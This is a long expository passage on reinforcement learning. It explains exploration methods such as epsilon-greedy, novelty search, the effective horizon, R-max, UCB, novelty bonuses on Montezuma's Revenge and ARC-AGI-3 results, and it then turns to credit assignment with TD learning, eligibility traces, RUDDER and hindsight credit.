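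Independent random moves also tend to cancel out. A robot that chooses its direction in an endless corridor by coin toss is typically only about ten squares from its start after 100 moves. *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension* (2026) describes a rover that explores in longer stretches. At each decision, it is equally likely to follow its policy or take a random action, and a random action has an even chance of continuing into the next step. This takes the rover further from its usual path. Neural networks can have a similar effect by accident. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) reports that a network with fixed random settings tends to send an agent along a smooth path, because it responds similarly to similar situations. Random exploration at the start of training may therefore cover much more ground than coin tosses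 would.

Epsilon-greedy also has a drawback late in training. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) notes that when it explores, it draws from all actions equally, including those the agent already has good reason to think are bad. People still use it because it is simple and often works. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gave the first general bounds on how much experience such methods need, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that these bounds were often too loose to be informative.

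### When a small reward points the wrong way

A small reward can lead an agent away from the best policy, as with the lock that paid 0.3 for a wrong first button. In another example, the robot is at the start of a longer corridor. If its first step is left, it gets 0.01 and the episode ends. If it steps right ten times in a row, it gets 1. If it steps left later, the episode ends with no reward.

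If the robot chooses every later step by tossing a coin, a first step right is worth 1/2⁹, or about 0.002, because the robot still needs nine heads in a row. A first step left is worth 0.01, five times as much. A policy-gradient update will therefore make left more likely on average, and an accurate table of Q-values will rank left higher. Both correctly reflect the robot's current behaviour, even though the best policy earns a hundred times as much as going left.

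The robot may still recover. Its rare successes also make it more likely to go right at the later steps, and once it goes right about 60% of the time at each of them, starting right becomes the better choice. If it followed the exact gradient in very small updates, its probability of starting right would fall to about 0.3 and then climb. But an agent that learns from samples gets the large reward only about once in its first 1,024 episodes, and less often as it turns left more. It may almost stop going right at the first step before it has improved at the later ones.

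In *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) tested an agent on chains of states where it could take a small reward at any point instead of continuing to a large one. Ordinary policy-gradient updates failed on a chain of 15 states, even though they used exact values instead of sampled estimates and the small reward was worth only a tenth as much as the best policy. The update changes behaviour in each state in proportion to how often the agent goes there, so behaviour at the far end of the chain hardly improved. With half of the updating spread evenly over all states, the agent solved a chain of 25 states, even when the small reward was worth 95% as much as the best policy. An ordinary agent can't fully copy this method, because it has to visit the far end to learn what actions there are worth.

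Starting episodes in different places would help. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that, for a standard type of policy, small steps along the exact gradient eventually lead to the best policy if an episode can start in any state. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, without such starts, an agent in a chain of states can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves.

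### Robots in a maze

A reward that looks like a sensible measure of progress can still mislead. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their standard method rewarded each network for how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out, and bred new networks from the highest scorers. The mazes had dead ends near the goal. A robot in one of these scored well, but a higher score required a route that first led away from the goal.

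The alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal. It scored each robot by how far its final position was from the nearest final positions of other robots, both current ones and those in an archive of earlier ones. The control was evolution with random scores.

| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
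| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

Novelty search needed an average of 18,274 network trials to solve the medium maze, compared with 56,334 for evolution that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning scores at random.

The open maze shows that novelty search worked in the closed mazes because walls left the robots with few new places to go, one of which was the goal. With two walls missing, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside. Novelty search also depended on what the researchers counted as new. When they treated all robots at the same distance from the goal as identical, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

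The added hint about distance misled the search, whereas a reward of 1 for reaching the goal would have ranked the robots correctly. Novelty search also maximises a number, but that number is chosen to keep the search from getting stuck, not to measure success.

### Learning from random play

Given all these ways to fail, the success of random exploration needs explaining. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for an explanation in BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. They used a program to list every situation that could arise in each environment, up to tens of millions, so they could calculate exact values instead of estimating them.

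They calculated the Q-values of the random policy, which are the expected returns from taking a given action now and acting at random afterwards. In about two thirds of the environments, an agent that always took the action with the highest such value would play perfectly. The short corridor has this property. From square 3, a step right followed by coin tosses reaches the dock three times in four, and a step left one time in four. An agent can therefore learn which move is better even from very poor play, provided that the play is equally poor after both moves.

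Laidlaw and colleagues then trained agents with PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They counted PPO as successful if it found a perfect policy within five million steps.

| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Best action by random-policy values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Best action by random-policy values is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

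PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with the property and 29% of those without it. This is good evidence that the property matters for PPO, but the two-thirds figure probably overstates how well random exploration works. The environments are popular benchmarks, and researchers may have favoured tasks that existing methods could learn, because a task on which every agent scores zero is little use for comparing algorithms. The episodes were also short, between 10 and 200 steps, partly because longer ones would have produced too many situations to list. Random play is much more likely to find a reward 50 steps away than one 5,000 steps away.

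*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the property always holds for one class of tasks. The environment must be deterministic, different sequences of actions must never lead to the same situation, and the only reward must be a pass or fail at the end. Writing a solution to a mathematical problem meets these conditions, since each added piece of text produces a new, longer text. The random policy's value for an action is proportional to the chance of passing if all later actions are random, so it is zero only if no continuation passes. If a solution can still be reached, the highest-valued action therefore keeps one reachable. The theorem does not cover the long corridor with the 0.01 reward, because that task has rewards of two different sizes.

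But the silent lock meets all the conditions. Its correct first button has a random-policy value of 1 in 275 billion, and the others have a value of 0. These values rank the buttons perfectly, but an agent would need hundreds of billions of episodes to detect the difference. Random text is no more likely to solve a mathematical problem, and He and colleagues' practical method starts from a pretrained language model rather than random text.

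### The effective horizon

A useful measure of difficulty therefore has to include how many random episodes it takes to tell good actions from bad ones. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on an algorithm they call GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It has two settings, k and m, and works as follows:

1. At the first time step, list every possible sequence of k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that begin with it and continue with random actions.
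3. Average the returns of those m episodes.
4. Take the sequence with the highest average, and fix its first action permanently.
5. Move on to the next time step. Start each new episode by replaying the actions fixed so far, and repeat until every action in the episode is fixed.

With A actions and episodes of T steps, there are T rounds, each with Aᵏ sequences, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode. The total is T²·Aᵏ·m steps. Let mₖ be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding a perfect policy with a given k. The effective horizon is

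H = min over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

so that GORP needs T²·Aᴴ steps if it uses the best settings. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with Aᵀ. A task is easy for random exploration when H is much smaller than T.

For the silent lock, H is about 20, the full length of the code. If the lock instead gave one point for every correct press before the first mistake, the correct button would always earn more than the others, whatever followed it, so one episode per button would be enough. With k = 1 and m = 1, H is 1, and GORP opens this lock as quickly as the one that clicks. GORP compares only total returns, so late rewards do not by themselves make a task hard for it, and it would open the lock just as quickly if all the points came at the end.

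Looking further ahead can stop an agent from following a misleading reward. In the long corridor, GORP with k = 1 and plenty of episodes values a step right at 0.002 and a step left at 0.01, so it goes left. With k = 4, it tries four steps right before acting randomly, values them at 1/64 (about 0.016), and goes right. It still needs many episodes to measure such small values, and H is about as long as the ten-step episode.

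Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that the effective horizon, H, is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about getting a chicken across a busy road. For a game of that length with three actions, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps. The estimate based on H is about 180 million, and PPO and DQN needed less than 1.5 million. Across BRIDGE, the estimates based on H were typically within a factor of 31 of what PPO needed. Their rank correlation with PPO's learning time was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. For comparison, DQN's learning time had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's.

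The effective horizon is more useful for explaining results than for forecasting them. Calculating it generally requires a complete list of an environment's situations, and anyone who has that list can work out the best policy directly. It also doesn't account for generalisation, where an agent applies what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

### Adding chance

GORP stores a list of actions, which works only in deterministic environments. In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the BRIDGE environments unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the agent's previous action would be repeated. In more than half of them, an agent could still get within 5% of the best return by choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy.

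An agent in such an environment may never see the same situation twice, so it can't average many episodes from one starting point. The researchers' new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network on random episodes to predict the return from any situation and action, including situations the agent hasn't met. To look k steps ahead, SQIRL repeats the training k − 1 times, each time using the highest predicted return from the next step as part of the target. Then it fixes its policy for the current time step and moves on to the next, as GORP does.

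PPO solved 96 of the 155 unpredictable environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that PPO and DQN both solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. Because SQIRL explores only by random play, this suggests that much of PPO and DQN's success also comes in environments where random play is informative. The comparison slightly favours SQIRL, since the researchers searched for the best values of k and m in each environment.

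In tests on six full-length Atari games, SQIRL also scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two. These results partly address the worry about short episodes. They do less to address the worry about the choice of tasks, because RL algorithms were already known to make progress on these standard games.

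## How much does deliberate exploration help?

An agent can keep track of what it has tried and seek out what it hasn't, instead of acting at random. For example, suppose the lock with four buttons and a 20-press code also has a display that shows how many correct presses the agent has made. A wrong press leads to a dead end, where no button does anything until the next episode. The reward is the same as before.

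An agent that presses buttons at random needs about 1.1 trillion episodes on average, with or without the display, while an agent that uses the display to explore needs at most 61.

### Assuming the best

One way to explore deliberately is to assume that anything untried is as good as it could possibly be. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, turned it into an algorithm with a guarantee. R-max keeps a table with an entry for every action in every state, where a state is a situation that the agent can recognise. It works as follows:

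1. Mark every entry as unknown. Assume that an unknown action pays the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps paying it.
2. Work out the best plan for the next T steps according to the table, and follow it.
3. After each action, record the reward and the next state.
4. Once the agent has tried an action often enough in a state, mark that entry as known and replace the assumption with what actually happened.
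5. Make a new plan and continue.

On the lock, trying each button once in each state is enough, because the same press there always has the same result. At first, all four buttons appear to pay 1. If the agent presses red and red is wrong, it spends the rest of the episode finding out that nothing works in the dead end, and tries green in the next episode. If green is right, the display shows 1 and the agent has four new buttons to test. In later episodes it will also go back to the two untested buttons at the start, since either might pay immediately. Each failed episode eliminates one wrong button, and there are 3 × 20 = 60 of them, so the lock opens by the 61st episode, after at most 1,220 presses.

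A more general argument gives a similar figure. In an environment without chance, R-max's table never underestimates what the agent can earn. If the agent completes an episode without meeting an unknown action, it gets exactly the return that the table predicted, and no policy can do better. Every episode that falls short must therefore test at least one new action. The lock has 21 states in which the agent presses a button: the 20 display readings from 0 to 19, and the dead end. The number of wasted steps is then at most states × actions × steps per episode, or

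21 × 4 × 20 = 1,680

instead of trillions. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) uses the same reasoning for an agent with a finite list of possible environments. The agent acts on the most favourable one that fits its experience, and picks another when something contradicts it. If nothing ever does, the agent is already behaving optimally, even if its belief is false.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-max also works when outcomes are partly random, and even against an opponent. With high probability, it comes close to the best achievable average reward within a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and T. That number can still be enormous. Their proof treats an action as known only after about (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ tries, where N is the number of states, Rmax the highest reward and ε the margin of error. For the lock, with T = 20 and ε = 0.01,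 that is about 4,700 trillion tries of every button in every state, thousands of times the number of possible codes. Anyone who uses R-max has to choose a much smaller number of tries. Rao and Whiteson add that R-max performs poorly in practice because its first exploration in each state is random.

Deliberate exploration can still make a great difference. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) describes a row of N states where the agent can step forwards or backwards and finds a reward only at the far end. An epsilon-greedy agent whose estimates all start at 0 needs 2^(N−1) episodes on average to discover the reward, which is about a million for 21 states. If the estimates start at 1, the agent's total loss grows only in proportion to N.

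### What exploration costs

When results depend on chance, a single try is weak evidence, so an agent should give up its optimism gradually. The UCB algorithm (for "upper confidence bound") does this for a choice between slot machines with unknown odds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give each machine i the score

average payout + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

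where n is the number of plays so far and nᵢ the number on that machine. The agent plays the machine with the highest score. Suppose machine A has paid 1 on 6 of its 10 plays, and machine B on 1 of its 2. A scores 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B scores 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08, so the agent plays B, despite its lower average. If B turns out to have paid on only 3 of its first 10 plays, the scores become 1.37 and 1.07, and the agent returns to A.

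Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward that an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. For longer tasks, let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes, and let each step pay between 0 and 1. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an optimistic algorithm can keep its regret to about

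H·√(SAK)

once K is large, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The highest possible return is H per episode, so the agent loses on average a fraction of about √(SA/K) of it. With the lock's 84 pairs of states and actions, this would be 10% after 8,400 episodes and 5% after 33,600. That is far more than 61 episodes, because the bound has to cover environments in which every result is uncertain.

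Optimism isn't always the most efficient way to explore. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) describes an environment with deterministic transitions where every optimistic algorithm's regret grows with the number of states, although a non-optimistic algorithm could avoid this growth in the long run. One weakness of optimism is that the agent never takes an action it knows to be inferior, even if it would learn a lot about the other actions by doing so.

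### When every state is new

All these guarantees depend on the number of states. The silent lock has no display, so the agent can tell situations apart only by which buttons it has already pressed, and every sequence of presses is a separate state. The agent has to choose a button in (4²⁰ − 1)/3 states, or about 367 billion. The bound of states × actions × steps is now about 29 trillion presses, more than it takes to try every code. Optimism doesn't help here, because every untried code looks equally promising. A language model writing a solution also reaches a new state with every word.

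An agent with too many states to visit has to generalise from those it has seen. The simplest way is to describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and to estimate Q-values by a weighted sum of them. Wen and Van Roy's algorithm, for deterministic environments, considers every set of weights that fits its experience and takes the action with the highest Q-value under any of them. They proved that if some weighted sum of the features gives the best policy's Q-values exactly, the agent acts suboptimally in at most d episodes, however many states there are.

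This guarantee disappears if the features are only nearly right. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2020) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent may then need exponentially many episodes, even if nothing in the environment is random. In the silent lock, for example, suppose the features of each sequence of presses are its own random list of about 11,000 numbers, each either +c or −c, with c chosen so that the squares of the numbers in a list add up to 1. Lists this long can be chosen so that multiplying any two different lists together, number by number, and adding up the results gives a total between −0.1 and 0.1. If the weights are the correct sequence's own list, the weighted sum is 1 for the correct sequence and within 0.1 of 0 for all the others, so it predicts every sequence's reward well. But the agent can't know these weights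 until it has found the code.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021) studied features that can express the right answer without error, and added randomness to the environment. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, they proved that the number of samples an agent needs to find that answer can still grow exponentially with d or H, whichever is smaller, even if the agent may return to any state it has visited and try again. Their environments have a very large number of actions, and both papers describe worst cases. Efficient learning is possible under stronger assumptions, for example that the features also determine the probability of each next state.

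### Exploring can be harder than predicting

Even an agent that can collect enough data may be unable to work out, in a reasonable time, what to do with it. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, studied this problem in environments where the agent sees something complicated, such as a camera image, that depends on one of a small number of hidden states. An unknown decoding function maps each observation to its hidden state. If the agent knew this function, it could use something like R-max on the hidden states.

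Earlier work had shown that such an agent doesn't need many episodes, even with a huge number of possible images. But the known algorithms take far too long to run because they may have to check every candidate decoding function. This difficulty might come from learning to recognise images, which neural networks handle well in practice. So Golowich and colleagues compared exploration with the matching prediction problem, which is to predict the label of a new image, given many images with labels that depend on the hidden state.

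They constructed a family of environments in which exploring takes longer than predicting by a factor that exceeds any fixed power of the problem's size. Exploring here means finding policies that reach every reachable hidden state, without any reward. The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography about the following puzzle. Someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of bits. You see random strings, each labelled according to whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong. You could find the positions by solving linear equations if all the labels were right, but nobody knows an efficient method when almost half of them are wrong. In these environments, predicting amounts to solving the puzzle with few wrong labels, and exploring amounts to solving it with many.

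The assumption is that the time needed must grow faster than any polynomial as the share of wrong labels approaches a half. This is a variant of the usual assumption, and it is plausible but unproven. The comparison also covers only prediction from data that some policy in these environments could have produced. For agents that do have a reward to pursue, Golowich and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can find a good policy in all such environments just by calling a perfect solver for the prediction problem. Better predictors therefore won't automatically solve the search problem, though the result doesn't show that exploration is hard in any environment people care about.

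### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers without such guarantees have mostly relied on extra rewards for novelty, and for years they tested these rewards on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984. The player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid. To earn the first 100 points, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, swing across on a rope, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key, and most mistakes kill him. DeepMind's DQN, which explored using epsilon-greedy, scored 0 in results published in 2015.

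With a table of states, an agent could add a bonus to the reward that shrinks each time it returns to the same state, such as 1/√N after N visits. But two screens of a video game are rarely identical. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues at DeepMind (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A program estimates the probability ρ of the current screen, learns from that screen, and then gives a new estimate ρ′. The pseudo-count is

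N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen has appeared often, seeing it again hardly changes the program's estimate, so N̂ is large and the bonus is small. A new screen that resembles earlier ones also counts as partly familiar. With this bonus, an agent averaged about 3,400 points.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler measure of novelty. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network's errors are small on screens like those it has often seen and large on new ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. Earlier agents earned bonuses for failing to predict the next screen, so they could get stuck in front of a television showing random noise, which never becomes predictable. Random network distillation mostly avoids this problem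 because the fixed network always gives the same list for the same screen. Agents trained with it averaged about 8,200 points.

Novelty bonuses have another weakness. An agent may use up the bonuses near the start of a promising route, go off to explore elsewhere and forget how to get back. Even if it remembers the way, the random actions it takes to explore may kill it before it arrives. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed *Go-Explore* to deal with both difficulties. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who had invented novelty search, were among its authors. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, treating screens that look alike when shrunk to a few blurry pixels as the same place, and repeats four steps:

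1. Choose a place from the archive, preferring those it has seldom visited.
2. Return there by loading a saved state of the game.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with the route. If there is a better route to an old place, replace the old route.

Go-Explore then trains a neural network on the best routes until it can follow them despite random disturbances. The method averaged over 43,000 points. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) puts this at 25% above a human expert.

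| Year | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN | 0 |
| 2016 | Pseudo-counts | about 3,400 |
| 2018 | Random network distillation | about 8,200 |
| 2019 | Go-Explore | about 43,000 |
| 2019 | Go-Explore, given the explorer's position, room and keys | about 650,000 |

These agents did not all have the same amount of experience, and loading saved states is a considerable advantage that a robot would not have. A later version of Go-Explore learned to travel back to places instead of loading them. Still, the game awarded points for the same things throughout, and almost all of the improvement came from how the agents searched. The score also depends heavily on which situations the method treats as different. In the last row, the same method used the designers' description of what matters in the game and scored about 15 times as many points.

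### An alarm that may never ring

In Montezuma's Revenge, an unfamiliar screen usually means that the explorer has got further into the pyramid. Novelty is less useful when an agent can keep finding it without learning anything. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, examined what an agent would do if it maximised such bonuses perfectly. (Intrinsic rewards are rewards for the agent's own experience, such as novelty or surprise, rather than for success at a task.)

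In one thought experiment, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent switches the machine on, it chooses one of two permanent modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but the display keeps responding to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that generates them, so seeing them teaches it nothing. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

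Inspection is a better way to explore than play mode. An agent that chose inspection can work out what the display might have shown by applying the known rule and tossing coins. An agent that chose play mode can't recover the missing answer, because an alarm that has been silent for a thousand steps may still ring later. Viteri and colleagues generalise this by defining one policy as exploring better than another if its record can be used to reproduce what the other would have observed, but not the other way round.

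Several well-known intrinsic rewards favour play mode:

- A count-based bonus pays more for observations that the agent has rarely seen. For any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection, since the active display keeps producing a variety of observations.
- A surprise bonus pays for observations to which the agent gave a low probability. Every best policy skips inspection here too, however patient the agent is, because coin tosses never stop being surprising.
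- Empowerment pays for the ability to influence future observations. In play mode the agent can control which digits appear, and after inspection it can't.

Viteri and colleagues also found that some rewards for changes in an agent's beliefs can favour the less informative of two policies. One remedy is to reward the total information the agent gains about which world is the real one, counting later gains as much as earlier ones. Better exploration then always earns more reward, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability.

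The alarm was built to make these rewards fail, and the results describe the policies that maximise them, which a real agent may never find. An agent may happen to learn the answer during training, before it settles on play mode. Even so, the example shows that a designer who rewards novelty can have the same problem as the designer of the kitchen robot, since the agent may maximise the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

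### A bonus is also a reward

The agents that mastered Montezuma's Revenge with a novelty bonus were maximising reward, as defenders of the reward-is-enough hypothesis might point out, because the bonus is itself a reward. But the bonus did not come from the task. The game gives no points for reaching a new screen, and researchers added the bonus because they noticed that the game's points were too rare to learn from. Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote "Reward is enough", used an exploration bonus in his 1990 program Dyna, and Brafman and Tennenholtz list that bonus among the forerunners of their method. The designer also has to decide what deserves a bonus. In Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, for example, an agent tries to cover all states and actions, but someone first has to give each of them a weight for its importance or difficulty.

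The task reward alone gives an agent a reason to explore if the agent has enough computing power, as in AIXI. Optimism and novelty bonuses encourage exploration with less computation, but people have to design them, and they work only as well as their assumptions fit the environment.

### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a harder set of games for testing exploration. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the only sign of success is that the next level begins. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed easier opening levels. Ordinary people can solve every game without having seen it before.

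The score for a level is based on the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the player needs, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI system needs 20, the system gets 25% of the credit. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Unlike the scores in Montezuma's Revenge, these scores therefore measure how efficiently a system explores as well as whether it succeeds.

Rudakov and colleagues tested a systematic explorer on six games from an early preview. The program records every distinct screen and every action tried there, then takes the shortest known route to an untested action, starting with clicks on objects that look like buttons. It doesn't learn a policy, and its method is close to what R-max does on the visible lock. With 4,000 actions per game, it solved 19 levels, compared with 9 for random play. On the three games where a comparison was available, a system built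 on the language model GPT-4.1 solved 5 levels and random play solved 6. Given eight hours, the systematic explorer solved 30 of the 52 levels, but taking so many actions would earn almost nothing under the final scoring rule. It failed mainly where there were too many possible screens to work through.

Language models then improved very quickly. In March 2026, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the new model scored 99.9%. It did so with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard software, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for later models:

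| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%. OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. This makes sense, because an agent that forgets what it has tried can't explore systematically, just as R-max would fail if its table were repeatedly erased.

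In one set of runs with preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. It kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it made up for each game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that explores in a similar way. The system forms a hypothesis about the rules, tests it with a short series of actions, and writes down what it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition that limited computing power, without a learned exploration policy or any training on the test games.

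These games may not require good exploration. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that simple strategies could solve all 25 of the games that ARC Prize had made public. This objection is weaker for the scores above, which come from harder games that the foundation keeps private. A more serious limit is that every game is deterministic and has a fixed goal, as ARC Prize points out, while a robot or a scientist often has neither a predictable environment nor a fixed goal.

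The number of actions also rules out the methods this section began with. An agent that knew nothing would have to test most of the 4,096 squares on the screen just to learn which ones respond to a click. People and language models click on whatever looks like a button. That guess comes from outside the game, and for the models it comes from earlier training.

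## How does an agent tell which actions earned the reward?

An agent that has explored well enough to succeed still has to work out what it did right. Marvin Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A program that learns chess or draughts has a clear measure of success, because it either wins or loses. But it makes many decisions in each game, and the result doesn't show which ones mattered. A player can blunder on move 12 and still win because the opponent blunders on move 30.

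### Forty thousand games for one move

Suppose an opening move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. An agent plays n games with the move and n without it, then compares the two win rates. The difference between them varies by chance, with a standard error of about √(0.5/n). When n is 20,000, the standard error is 0.005, so the true difference of 0.01 is two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even after these 40,000 games, the agent would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the agent needs about 39,000 games of each kind.

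Larger effects are much easier to detect. A move that raises the chance of winning to 60% can be detected after about 200 games with the move and 200 without it. The same games can provide evidence about many moves at once if the agent varies the moves independently. But luck in the rest of the game obscures each small advantage, and no method that uses only results can avoid this. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states formally that a learner that sees only outcomes can't tell a right step from a wrong one unless the two lead to different distributions of outcomes.

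### Waiting for the result, or estimating it

The simplest way to value a situation is to wait and see what happens. In Monte Carlo learning, an agent that has visited situation s plays on to the end of the episode and then moves its estimate V(s) towards the return G that it collected from s onwards:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. These targets are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, but they have high variance because G depends on every lucky break and mistake after s.

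In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the agent updates its estimate after every step, using its own estimate of what will follow:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the examples below. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, δ, which is positive when a step turns out better than the agent expected.

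A simple example is a robot that walks along a track of 20 squares and gets a reward of 1 when it steps off the end. All its value estimates start at 0, and α is 1. With TD learning, the first run changes only the value of square 20, which rises to 1, because every earlier step brings no reward and leads to a square with a value of 0. On the second run, the step from square 19 to square 20 produces an error, which raises the value of square 19 to 1. The value of 1 spreads back one square per run and reaches the first square on run 20, whereas Monte Carlo learning sets all 20 values correctly after one run. With a smaller α of 0.1, Monte Carlo learning raises the first square's value above one half in 7 runs, while TD learning takes about 200.

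TD learning does better than Monte Carlo when outcomes depend partly on luck and many routes lead through the same situations. Suppose a new opening leads to a position that the agent has already reached 10,000 times, winning 70% of those games. A TD update immediately moves the value of the preceding position towards 0.7, while a Monte Carlo update moves it towards 1 or 0, depending on who wins this game. TD learning therefore has lower variance, but it is biased as long as the estimates it relies on are wrong.

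Eligibility traces allow a compromise between TD and Monte Carlo learning. The agent keeps a fading record of the situations it has visited and applies each TD error to all of them at once. A situation it left k steps ago gets (γλ)ᵏ of the full change, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, this is plain TD learning, and if λ is 1, it is equivalent to Monte Carlo learning. On the track, with λ at 0.9 and α at 1, the first square's value rises to 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, after a single run.

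To turn values into credit for actions, an agent can use the advantage

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation. In a policy-gradient update, the advantage can replace R − b, which gives the same credit to every action in an episode. PPO usually estimates the advantage as δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with values from a separate neural network called a value network. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the choice of λ as the same trade between bias and variance.

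### Paying for the key when the agent finds it

Suppose that an agent can pick up a key at step 3, and that a door at step 20 opens only if it has the key. RUDDER, a method from 2019, gives credit for the key at once. It trains a model to predict an episode's return from the part played so far, and then pays the agent for each change in the prediction:

cₜ = R̂(steps 0 to t) − R̂(steps 0 to t − 1)

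If the prediction is 0.1 at the start, jumps to 0.8 when the agent picks up the key and ends at 1 when the door opens, the agent receives a reward of 0.7 for picking up the key and a total of 0.2 for everything else. These rewards always add up to the last prediction minus the first. Rewarding the agent early removes the variance that comes from waiting, but an inaccurate prediction model introduces bias. The model also needs enough examples of successes and failures to learn that keys matter.

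Hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, starts from the result and measures how much more common an action was before successes than in general. In the five-square corridor, a robot that tosses a coin goes right on its first step half the time, but three quarters of the episodes that end at the dock began with a step right. The ratio, 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, is the factor by which that step multiplies the chance of success, which is 0.75 after a step right and 0.5 overall. An agent can learn such ratios from all its past episodes, which reduces variance, though errors in the learned ratios introduce bias. Learning the ratios doesn't give the agent any extra information. If half of an agent's games start with the opening move that adds one percentage point to its chance of winning, the move appears in about 50.5% of its wins and 49.5% of its losses, and telling these two shares apart again takes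 about 20,000 wins and 20,000 losses.

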